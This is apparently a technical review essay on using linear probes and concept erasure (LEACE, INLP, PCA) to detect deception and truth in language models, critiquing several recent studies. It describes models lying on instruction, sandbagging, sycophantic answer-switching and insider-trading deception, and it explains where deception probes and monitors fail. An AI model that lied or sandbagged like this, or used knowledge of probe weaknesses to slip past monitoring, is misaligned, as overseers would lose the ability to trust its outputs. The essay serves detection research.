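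Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear predictors can't improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. This explains why removing the mean shift works. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation. Under a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at that average score. If honest and deceptive activations have the same average, they also have the same average score, so predicting that score for every example does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant predictor lowers its logistic loss.

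Erasing a binary label requires removing only one direction, because two classes have only one difference between their averages. For 18 parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues' method removed 17 dimensions from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported a similar result for gender in word vectors, where one projection along the difference in means worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

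The eraser that Belrose and colleagues derived, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), changes the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes, with $m$ as the overall average activation and $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, their formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - m)}{w \cdot \mu}\;\mu$$

LEACE therefore measures each activation with the LDA direction and subtracts along the mean shift. In the example with shift (1, 3) and groups of equal size, it changes activations by an average squared distance of 7.5, compared with 10.7 for an ordinary projection that removes the mean shift.

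The LEACE theorem guarantees success with one direction for any binary label, including one that groups unrelated kinds of lie, so this success is not evidence that a model has a single deception direction. Suppose honest activations are centred at (0, 0), one kind of lie at (3, 0) and another at (0, 3), all with a variance of 1 in every direction. With equal numbers of both kinds, the overall mean shift is (1.5, 1.5). Removing it leaves one axis, on which the first kind of lie averages 2.12, the second averages −2.12 and honest replies average 0. A linear probe trained to detect lies in general now does no better than chance, but one trained on either kind alone still separates that kind from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.93.

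In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) document the same problem in image models. After LEACE had equalised the overall averages for one attribute of a photograph, that attribute could still be read among photographs that shared a second attribute. This happened in all four models they tested on 85 pairs of attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues had noted earlier that a linear classifier might fail to detect gender across a whole set of biographies but still detect it among the biographies of nurses alone. For deception, one should therefore repeat the test within each scenario.

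He and colleagues point out that equal averages also don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score. If three honest replies all score 0 and three deceptive ones score 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67. Non-linear information can remain as well. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy from the word vectors that had gone through 35 rounds of INLP.

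The guarantee is also limited to the data used to fit the eraser. Punglia and colleagues fitted language subspaces on one set of maths problems and removed them from activations for another set. At selected layers, removing ten dimensions cut the original language classifier's accuracy to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three of the four models. But a classifier retrained on the altered activations was over 99.7% accurate in every setting they tried. The drop in the original classifier's accuracy shows only that it relied on the removed directions. Checking whether the information is gone requires training a new classifier on the altered activations and testing it on unseen examples.

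### When kinds of lie have different directions

Comparing mean shifts from several kinds of deception avoids the limits of a single binary label. However, the number of dimensions that the shifts span doesn't determine whether one detector can work for all of them. In the following examples, the variance within each group is 1 in every direction:

| Mean shifts of two kinds of lie | Dimensions spanned | AUROC of one kind's probe on the other | Best shared detector |
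|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 2 | 0.50 | AUROC of 0.93 on both |
| (3, 0) and (−3, 0) | 1 | 0.02 | None above 0.5 on both |

If two kinds of lie have shifts (3, 0) and (0, 3), a probe trained on one can't detect the other. The direction (1, 1)/√2 detects both almost as well as their own probes, which have an AUROC of 0.98. If the shifts are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), an SVD finds a one-dimensional subspace because it squares the scores, which removes their signs. But any direction on which one kind of lie scores higher than honest replies gives the other kind a lower score than honest replies. In general, some direction gives every kind of lie a higher average score than honest replies unless a weighted average of the shifts, with no negative weights, is zero.

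Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that poor transfer between datasets doesn't rule out a shared direction, since training on all the datasets together may recover one. The example with shifts (3, 0) and (0, 3) shows that they are right. But successful joint training is weak evidence that the model has a general representation of lying. A handful of mean shifts in thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, and when they are, some direction gives them all a score of exactly 1, even if the kinds of lie are unrelated. That direction may be a poor detector. In the example with orthogonal shifts of length 3, the best shared direction has an AUROC of 0.93 for two kinds of lie and only 0.76 for nine. Testing on a kind of lie absent from the training data is again more informative.

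How well a probe transfers depends on the noise as well as on the angle between directions. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be LDA probes for two kinds of lie, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within the groups of the second kind, and let $D_B$ be the number of standard deviations by which $w_B$ separates them. The first probe then separates the second kind's groups by

$$\delta_{A \to B} = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}\; D_B$$

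The fraction is a cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more, and it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores within a group. The two INLP directions from the earlier example have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a weighted cosine of 0.625. Ying and colleagues used a close variant, based on the covariance of all the test data, and found that it predicts transfer better than the ordinary cosine ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.56). So neither a small angle nor a right angle between two deception directions is enough to show whether they detect the same lies.

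When the weighted cosine is negative, the transfer AUROC is below 0.5. One of the probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* has an AUROC of 0.147 on another dataset, so reversing its sign would give 0.853. A value this far below 0.5 indicates that the probe found something the two datasets share, but that its relation to the labels is reversed between them.

Values only slightly below 0.5 are harder to interpret. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies, sampling error alone moves the AUROC of an unrelated direction by about 0.03. Chance overlap between directions can move it more. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations have fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although each is a list of 8,192 numbers. Suppose the best probe for some kind of lie separates the groups by five standard deviations. A random direction would typically have an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52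 if the activations varied equally in all 8,192 dimensions, but between 0.36 and 0.64 if they varied equally in only 100. Chance overlap could therefore easily produce an AUROC of 0.4, but is much less likely to produce one of 0.147.

The way researchers label the data may also reverse a direction. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, as in the persona stimuli for LAT. They labeled *true* statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, presumably because it had learned to give true statements high scores. A direction for compliance can cause the same reversal if lying follows the prompt in one dataset and violates it in the other. Such a direction may explain von Klinski and colleagues' result for the honesty vector. Both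 kinds of reversal can occur even if the model doesn't represent the two kinds of lie in opposite ways.

### When several directions change behaviour

A direction can predict lies without helping to produce them. Belrose and colleagues found a similar mismatch for parts of speech in BERT. Linear probes identified them best in the earlier layers, but erasing them damaged the model's predictions most at layer 11. Showing that several directions control deception therefore requires changing the activations and comparing the effect with that of a random direction or subspace of the same size.

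Two orthogonal directions that both make a model lie may work through the same mechanism. For a small change of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction $v$, the model's tendency to lie changes by about $\varepsilon\,(g \cdot v)$, where $g$ is the gradient of that tendency with respect to the activation. Suppose $g$ is (1, 0), so only the horizontal axis matters. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal, yet each has about 71% of the effect of an equal step along the horizontal axis. A researcher who tested only those two would report two directions that control lying.

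Better evidence would be two directions with different effects. For instance, one might make the model deny insider trading without changing its answers to factual questions, while the other did the reverse. Another test would be to add the first direction while holding the score on the second fixed at the layer where the first is added and at all later layers. Later layers matter because a change along one direction at layer 10 may affect the reply only by changing the score on another direction at layer 15.

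In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test a whole subspace, using categories such as animals and countries. They draw random points from the subspace, move the model's activations towards each point and read the resulting text. If the subspace represents animals, every point should produce text about animals, and the animals should differ between points. Likewise, most points in a deception subspace should produce deception, ideally of more than one kind.

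They also compared subspaces through the origin with affine subspaces, which have the same kind of directions but start from an offset, in this case the average activation for the concept. Affine subspaces steered more reliably, and most of the advantage came from the offset, not the choice of directions. A deception subspace centred on the average deceptive activation could work for the same reason, with the offset alone causing the lies. An important control is therefore to keep the offset and replace the directions with random ones.

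The choice of outcome measure can also make an intervention look better than it is. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 ways of editing language subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B to improve its answers to maths problems in eleven languages:

| Edit | Correct answers (%) | Replies in the right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten dimensions, half removed | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
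| One dimension, fully removed | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

Removing half of the component in a ten-dimensional subspace gave the most correct answers, but partly because it switched the model to another language. Removing one dimension gave the best combined result, an improvement of 1.6 points that may partly reflect choosing the best of 37 attempts. Counting every false answer as a lie would be a similar mistake in experiments on lying. A stricter measure would count a reply as a lie only if it is coherent and contradicts the answer the model still gives when asked neutrally under the same edit. Otherwise, steering that causes errors or changes what the model believes could appear to cause deception.

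## Counting directions within one kind of deception

Researchers in two studies have tried to count the directions behind a single kind of instructed deception. Boxo and colleagues deleted probe directions one at a time and counted the rounds of deletion. Sachin Kumar, in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gave a probe increasing numbers of principal components and recorded how its AUROC rose. Neither count supports the conclusion, drawn in both studies, that deception involves more than one direction. Kumar's tests of whether a probe works on other datasets are better evidence, though they address a different question.

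### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Boxo and colleagues studied four Qwen 2.5 chat models and two DeepSeek reasoning models from the same family, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in subjects such as business ethics, marketing and sociology. They filtered the questions by having a language model rate how much each one depended on recalling facts and how easily an argument for each option could persuade an expert.

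The researchers then gave the model under study a question with two options and asked it to write a short, persuasive argument for one of them. They told the model that persuasiveness could take priority over accuracy and that it should not mention the other option. They labelled an argument deceptive if it supported the wrong option. Their probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the final token.

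Unlike honest and dishonest personas, this design gives both classes the same instructions and changes only the assigned option, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "dishonest". It could still succeed by detecting that an argument is false or implausible, which doesn't require the model to represent any intention to mislead. Boxo and colleagues describe their probes as competitive with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the question and the argument. Much of the label must therefore be recoverable from the text. The researchers acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

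Probe accuracy was below 70% in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, about 80% in Qwen 7B and 14B, and about 90% in DeepSeek 7B. Part of this trend may come from the data, because smaller models were worse at arguing for the option they received. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the replies from Qwen 1.5B as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for Qwen 14B. Smaller models also get fewer answers right, and a model that can't distinguish the right option from the wrong one is less likely to process the two arguments differently.

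Boxo and colleagues used INLP to check that the probes had learned deception and not a correlated feature. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and after nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. They conclude that the larger models have tens to hundreds of directions related to deception.

### What nearly 100 rounds can show

INLP can't serve as that reliability check. If the probes had learned how plausible an argument sounds, that signal could remain detectable after many rounds, just as a signal for deception could.

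The count of directions depends on which direction one deletes in each round. Boxo and colleagues deleted the probe's direction. If they had instead deleted the mean shift of their training data, then by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear classifier trained on that data could have beaten a constant guess, and the count would have been 1 for the same models and arguments.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats erasure as a game in which one player chooses a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions, and the other trains the best linear classifier on what remains. For gender, removing one dimension erased the information that a linear classifier could use. A count of 1 would not be evidence for a single deception direction either. If the count can be 1 or 100 depending on the algorithm, it doesn't measure a property of the model.

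The rise from 20 rounds to nearly 100 may also have causes other than richer representations of deception. A probe that starts at 90% accuracy has further to fall than one that starts at 65%. Larger models tend to have longer activation vectors, which gives INLP more directions with different amounts of noise to remove. The number of rounds also depends on when accuracy counts as chance, because accuracy may decline very slowly near the end, and Boxo and colleagues don't give a rule for this. Sampling error alone moves an accuracy of 50% by about 2.5 points with 400 test arguments and about 5 points with 100, so a larger test set could reveal a faint signal for more rounds.

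One could check the count by running INLP on two groups of activations that differ along a single known direction. To create them, one would take only the activations from arguments for right answers, split them at random into two halves, and add the same vector to every activation in one half, choosing its length so that the first probe is as accurate as the original deception probe. If INLP needed dozens of rounds to remove this difference, the original 100 rounds would not be evidence of 100 directions.

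The result shows that the signal isn't confined to the direction the first probe used. For monitoring, this means a newly trained probe might still detect deceptive arguments if a model's activations stopped varying along that direction. However, a single mean shift is enough to produce this redundancy.

### Lies on request in Gemma 3

Kumar's single-author paper, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, was accepted by an ACL 2026 workshop, according to Kumar. Kumar tested four instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions, about a third from MMLU and the rest from two open-ended question collections. Each model answered every question twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with one asking for a deliberately false answer. Kumar trained logistic regression on the activation at the last token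 of the reply, and at the best layer the AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 in all four models.

The models often failed to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies contained the correct answer, and Kumar kept them in the dataset with their original labels. This made it possible to compare the probe's performance on successful and failed lies:

| Model | AUROC where the lie succeeded | AUROC where the lie failed |
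|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The check for whether a lie succeeded was a crude search for the stored answer in the reply, so it counted a reply that set the musical *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie because the stored answer was "WWII". Such mistakes make the comparison somewhat less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain why the two groups gave almost identical results. Some replies counted as failed lies were indeed correct answers, such as "beaver" for the mammal that builds a lodge.

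Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, not whether the deception succeeds. He leaves open whether it responds to an intention to deceive, which a model could form and then fail to carry out, but he thinks recognition of the prompt fits the results better.

The scores at different layers support the same conclusion. In every model, the AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers. Kumar suspected that early layers mainly encode the system prompt and excluded the first 30% when choosing the best layer. But this exclusion can't remove information about the prompt, which can remain in the residual stream at every later layer.

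The reply's vocabulary explains little of the result. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.56 for the 1B model, 0.55 for the 4B model, and slightly below 0.5 for the two larger ones. Kumar also tested whether the probe was measuring entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. The correlation between entropy and probe score was at most 0.454 in absolute value across the study's three datasets, and removing the variation associated with entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. Probes trained only on plain replies often failed when the prompt also requested a style such as pirate speech. The loss depended heavily on the layer. In the 27B model, the average AUROC was 0.485 at layer 27 and about 0.92 at layer 34. Adding a few styles to the training data largely removed the loss.

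Any dimensions counted from this dataset are therefore those that distinguish the two prompts. The count would apply to lying only if the model represents an instruction to lie in the same way as the lie itself.

### One component, five components and the full probe

Kumar applied PCA to the training activations, kept the first $k$ components and trained a probe on those $k$ scores:

| Input to the probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
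|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 components | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 20 components | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Full activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

He rejects the single-direction hypothesis because of the low scores in the first row. But he defines that hypothesis as the claim that some unit vector $w$ and constant $b$ give the probability of deception as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the equation for logistic regression, apart from the length of the weight vector, which only affects how sharply the probability changes. The full probe in the last row therefore meets his definition, and the hypothesis holds about as well as it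 could within this dataset.

The first row tests only whether the first principal component is a good deception direction. There was little reason to expect this, because Kumar ran the PCA on the activations themselves and not on difference vectors. The first component could therefore reflect the topic, the length of the reply or whether the question was multiple-choice. LAT is designed to cancel that kind of variation, so the row does not test LAT's reading vector either.

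The AUROCs also roughly show how the signal is spread across the components. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.609 means the groups' averages are 0.39 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.999 means they are 4.4 apart. If the components also vary independently within each group, their squared separations add up. The first component would then supply less than 1% of the total squared separation in the 1B model and roughly 8% in the 12B model. Components 2 to 20 would supply about three quarters of the total in the 1B model.

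The direction that separates the two prompts has small parts along many principal components. In the appendix, Kumar similarly says that the probe's weights don't line up with a single dominant direction of the activations. That is a fair description of the data, but he is wrong to treat it as proof that the signal is "genuinely multidimensional".

Kumar also compared the linear probe with a non-linear classifier, a small neural network trained on the same activations, which scored between 0.998 and 1.000. The linear probe's score was already almost perfect, so this dataset is too easy to show whether a second score would help. The same experiment would be more informative on examples where the best linear probe reaches only 0.8 or 0.9.

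### A significance test that components could not pass

In the permutation test, Kumar randomly reversed the signs of the difference vectors 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting variances as the threshold. No component exceeded the threshold in any analysis. He infers from this that deception consists of many weak features, each below the threshold, and that a probe combines them.

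This result is almost inevitable because reversing a difference vector's sign doesn't change how much it contributes to the variance around zero, a problem Kumar doesn't discuss.

The paper doesn't state whether the PCA was centred. Without centring, every ratio between the original and randomised variances would be exactly 1. The reported ratios of the first component's variance to the threshold show that this isn't what happened:

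| Data | 4B: share of variance | 4B: ratio to threshold | 27B: share of variance | 27B: ratio to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 16.2% | 0.860 | 90.2% | 0.989 |
| Role-play | 86.7% | 0.998 | 70.7% | 0.991 |
| Belief contradiction | 79.8% | 0.798 | 61.4% | 0.985 |
| All three pooled | 84.6% | 0.985 | 76.1% | 1.000 |

These ratios imply that the PCA was centred, which removed the mean shift from the original differences but not from the randomised ones.

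A strong shared shift therefore makes the result look worse. Suppose the differences have a variance of 1 in every direction around a mean shift of length 3. The largest variance is 1 in the centred original data and about 10 in the randomised data, giving a ratio of 0.1. With no mean shift, the ratio would be about 1. The test detects no significant component in either case, even though honest and deceptive replies differ by a large, consistent shift only in the first.

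In six of the eight analyses, the ratio is at least 0.985, so the mean shift can add only about 1.5% to the variance along the first component. The average difference between deceptive and honest replies on that component is then at most about an eighth of the standard deviation of the differences. In the 27B model, for example, one component accounts for 90.2% of the variance in the differences for instructed lies but carries very little of the shift between the two prompts. LAT would probably have returned that component as its reading vector, even with alternating signs. A researcher who saw only the 90.2% might have taken it for a very clear deception direction.

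Randomly reversing whole vectors is a valid test for a mean shift, based on the length of the average difference, but it can't count directions. Each reversal is equivalent to swapping the labels "honest" and "deceptive" within a pair. If the prompt had no effect, the original average should be no longer than the averages after random swaps.

Counting components requires a randomisation that breaks the correlations between entries of the vectors. The standard method, described in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017), shuffles each column of the data separately. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, instead randomly flip the sign of each entry independently. For example, the four vectors (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1) have variance 2 along the diagonal and 0 at right angles to it. Flipping the signs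 of whole vectors always leaves them on the diagonal. Flipping individual entries also produces vectors such as (1, −1), so the expected variance becomes 1 in both directions, which is less than the original variance of 2 along the diagonal.

Hong and colleagues prove that their method rarely finds a component in pure noise, provided that the noise is symmetric and independent from entry to entry. Activations don't fit that assumption well, because their entries are correlated for many reasons unrelated to lying. Even a valid test would therefore detect components for topic or reply length alongside any for deception. The number of components can also depend heavily on the method. On one set of quasar spectra, the methods that Hong and colleagues compared selected from 1 to 1,080 components, and their own method selected 2 or 4, depending on the comparison rule.

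The faulty permutation test also affected Kumar's conclusion about whether deception forms a cone, a set of directions that signal deception while their opposites don't. Because no component passed, he decided that the tests for a cone couldn't be meaningfully applied and called the hypothesis inconclusive.

### Testing the probes on other datasets

The study's best evidence against a universal deception direction comes from transfer between datasets. Kumar built two further datasets. One has 1,000 role-play scenarios in which a character has to deceive someone. The other, D-MASK, has examples where an answer contradicts the model's estimated belief. He cites a 2026 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues as its source, so its results are not results on the MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues. Kumar also planned a fourth dataset on sandbagging, where a model deliberately fails a test of its abilities.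 He couldn't build it because at most one example per model drew a correct answer under an honest prompt and an incorrect one under a sandbagging prompt.

Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out examples from its own dataset, but the results on the other datasets were very different. The last two rows below are averages of the six entries above them.

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
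|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → belief contradiction | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → belief contradiction | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradiction → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief contradiction → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
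| Average AUROC | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |
| Average distance from 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.202 | 0.136 | 0.174 |

Kumar predicted that a probe trained on any one dataset would score at least 0.90 on all the others if there were a single deception direction. None of the 24 transfer scores reached 0.90. None of these probes is therefore a general lie detector, but the scores don't rule out a shared direction, because each probe was trained on only one dataset.

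In the 4B model, the role-play probe detects instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.874, but the probe for instructed lies scores only 0.512 on role-play. The angle between the two directions can't explain this asymmetry by itself, because it is the same in both cases. The datasets may differ in background variation, and the two scores may come from different layers, since Kumar evaluated each probe at the layer that was best for its own training data.

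He concludes that the kinds of deception become increasingly disjoint as models grow. But the average AUROC rises slightly from 1B to 12B and drops only at 27B. Much of that drop comes from scores far below chance, such as 0.147 and 0.222, which unrelated directions would rarely produce. The average distance from 0.5 is larger at 27B than at 1B. These results are therefore better described as reversed than disjoint, and the reversal could come from how the datasets define and produce deception as well as from the model.

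To check whether the choice of layer caused the poor transfer, Kumar retrained the probes for the 12B and 27B models at the layer that was best for the test dataset. This didn't help, as the average AUROC fell by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model. In the 27B model, the score for transfer from belief contradiction to instructed lies fell from 0.402 to 0.298.

However, the averages in this comparison don't agree with the transfer matrix. For the original layers, Kumar gives an average transfer AUROC of 0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B, while the matrix's cross-dataset entries average 0.575 and 0.418. The summary may accidentally include the probes' scores on their own datasets, since averaging all nine entries for each model gives 0.716 and 0.612, close to the reported figures but not equal to them. If so, transfer was considerably worse than the summary indicates. Until the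 discrepancy is resolved, the individual entries are a safer basis for conclusions than the summary.

The layer comparison is also limited because the "best" layer for a dataset is close to arbitrary. For instructed lies, the AUROC stayed above 0.996 at every layer beyond the first 30%, so tiny differences determined which layer ranked highest. When Kumar resampled the data, the 95% interval for the best layer in the 4B model ran from 3% to 94% of the way through the network. The layer that scores highest on one dataset also may not be the one where a probe transfers best, and finding that layer would require comparing transfer scores across the whole network.

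## Whether different kinds of lie share a direction

Two kinds of lie could have unrelated directions, directions that partly overlap, or the same direction with opposite signs. A poor transfer score, like most of those in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, doesn't show which of these is true, and could also come from quirks of the datasets. The clearest results concern a simpler property, whether a statement is true. In most of those experiments, the model processes statements that someone else wrote and has no reason to deceive anyone. The results are relevant to lying only because most lies are false statements that the model could represent as false.

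### The word "not"

Classifiers that separate true statements from false ones often fail when the statements contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) investigated why in *Truth is Universal*. They took six sets of affirmative statements, on topics such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and inserted "not" to make six negated sets. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. They recorded each statement's last-token activation at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart.

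They model the activation for statement $j$ in set $i$ as

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the set, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for an affirmative set and −1 for a negated one. Ordinary least squares gives the two directions. With balanced data the solution is simple. Let $A$ be the average true activation minus the average false one for affirmative statements, and $N$ the same difference for negated statements. Then

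$$t_G = \frac{A + N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{A - N}{4}$$

The general truth direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements learns something close to $A$, which combines the two directions, so it fails on negated statements, where $t_P$ changes sign.

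The result is convincing because $t_G$ worked on topics left out of the fit, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. Being able to compute $t_G$ and $t_P$ is not evidence by itself, because any two shifts have a sum and a difference.

Bürger and colleagues also ran PCA on the average true and average false activations of each set, after subtracting the set's overall average. These averages come in opposite pairs, so this amounts to an SVD of the mean shifts. The first two components explained over 60% of the variance in the averages, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. These components closely matched $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding the other sentence types and German sentences produced no clear third component.

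After the researchers projected out the plane, a new direction still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. They attribute the remaining separation to features that happen to correlate with truth within one topic. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

Their lie detector, TTPD, combines the score on $t_G$ with a score for whether the statement is negated, which in effect adjusts the threshold. They compared it with three other classifiers trained on the same affirmative and negated statements:

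| Classifier | Accuracy on unseen topics (%) | Accuracy on role-play lies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| Difference in means | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 | 73 |

The role-play lies came from 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent needs to sell a house with a hidden termite problem. One of the researchers sorted the model's 208 replies by hand, and the test used only the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguous truthful replies. The 93.8% figure therefore excludes half of the replies, presumably including the hardest.

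A detector trained on statements about cities and animals still worked on lies that the model wrote itself, which is encouraging. Difference in means, which uses a single direction and a threshold, came within 3.3 points of TTPD, so including negated statements in the training data probably mattered more than the extra dimension. A detector of false statements could do well on this test without detecting any intention to mislead the buyer, because the clear lies were false in the scenario.

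### The plane changes from layer to layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. From the middle layers onwards, they worked on both.

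They then measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 0.38 of it and $t_G$ for about 0.10. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers $t_G$ took over. If the two directions are orthogonal, the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated shifts is

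$$\frac{\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2}$$

This gives about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The directions for the two kinds of truth can therefore appear opposite, unrelated or similar depending on the layer, even with the same statements and the same model.

Poulis and colleagues suggest that the early probes capture surface features such as polarity. The coefficient of $t_P$, $\tau p$, suggests a more specific feature, because it is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without any "not". For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so $\tau p$ is −1, the same as the truth value of "Paris is in Australia". The early layers may represent whether the city and the country match, before the model has taken the "not" into account. If so, the reversal is real but comes from an intermediate step in working out whether the statement is true.

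Directions also varied with the task. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. The two-city version can be solved by checking two facts, without really counting. The truth of arithmetic statements became detectable in later layers than the truth of simple facts, and probes trained on one-step equations did worse on two-step equations and worse still on three-step ones. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

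Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the directions. For simple facts, probes trained with and without this question were almost orthogonal, while differently worded questions gave similar directions. The question also helped some probes transfer from arithmetic to facts. LAT's concept template also asks the model to consider a statement's truthfulness, so a LAT vector and a probe trained on bare statements could be nearly orthogonal even if both separate truth from falsehood well.

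A direction that researchers call "truth" may also track the answer the model is about to give. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict the instructed "True" or "False" output from intermediate activations under both honest and deceptive instructions. A model that follows an instruction to lie outputs the opposite of the truth, so a probe for the output would appear to change sign if its labels were based on the facts, even though its relation to the output had not changed.

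### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues propose that some truth directions in models work in every domain, some in several and some in only one. They tested this mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, using five sets of statements that cover truth by definition, empirical truth, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction and ethical truth. Four of the sets have about 1,200 statements each, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and the researchers filtered. They added role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios from earlier studies, plus two new sets of lies.

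For sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science and maths questions with no context. They asked again after a user claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matched honest case, the user suggested the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. In the other new set, the expectation-inverted one, the prompt asks for a dishonest persona and they label true statements as lies.

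Probes trained on any one kind of truth transferred well to the other four. The probe for definitional truth, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But scores on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies were only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, but this is weak evidence of a shared representation because the probe had been trained on every domain it was tested on.

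One possible explanation for the sycophancy result is that the model sometimes believed the supposed expert, in which case its new answer was not a lie. It switched less often when it was confident in its original answer, which is consistent with some of the switches being honest changes of mind. The researchers found similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the expert could also have persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer.

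The score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies suggests that the dishonest persona weakens or disturbs the ordinary truth direction, or that the probe responds to both truth and compliance with the prompt. A probe for truth alone should score near 0 here, because the "lies" are true statements. A probe for compliance alone should score near 1 if it had learned to treat compliance as honest, because the true statements are the ones that break the instruction.

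### Isolating general and specific directions

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues used a layered version of INLP:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, delete its direction and repeat.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of domains that still share a signal.
3. Train separate probes for each domain on whatever is left.

The first shared direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four directions also worked across domains. The directions found in the last step were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others.

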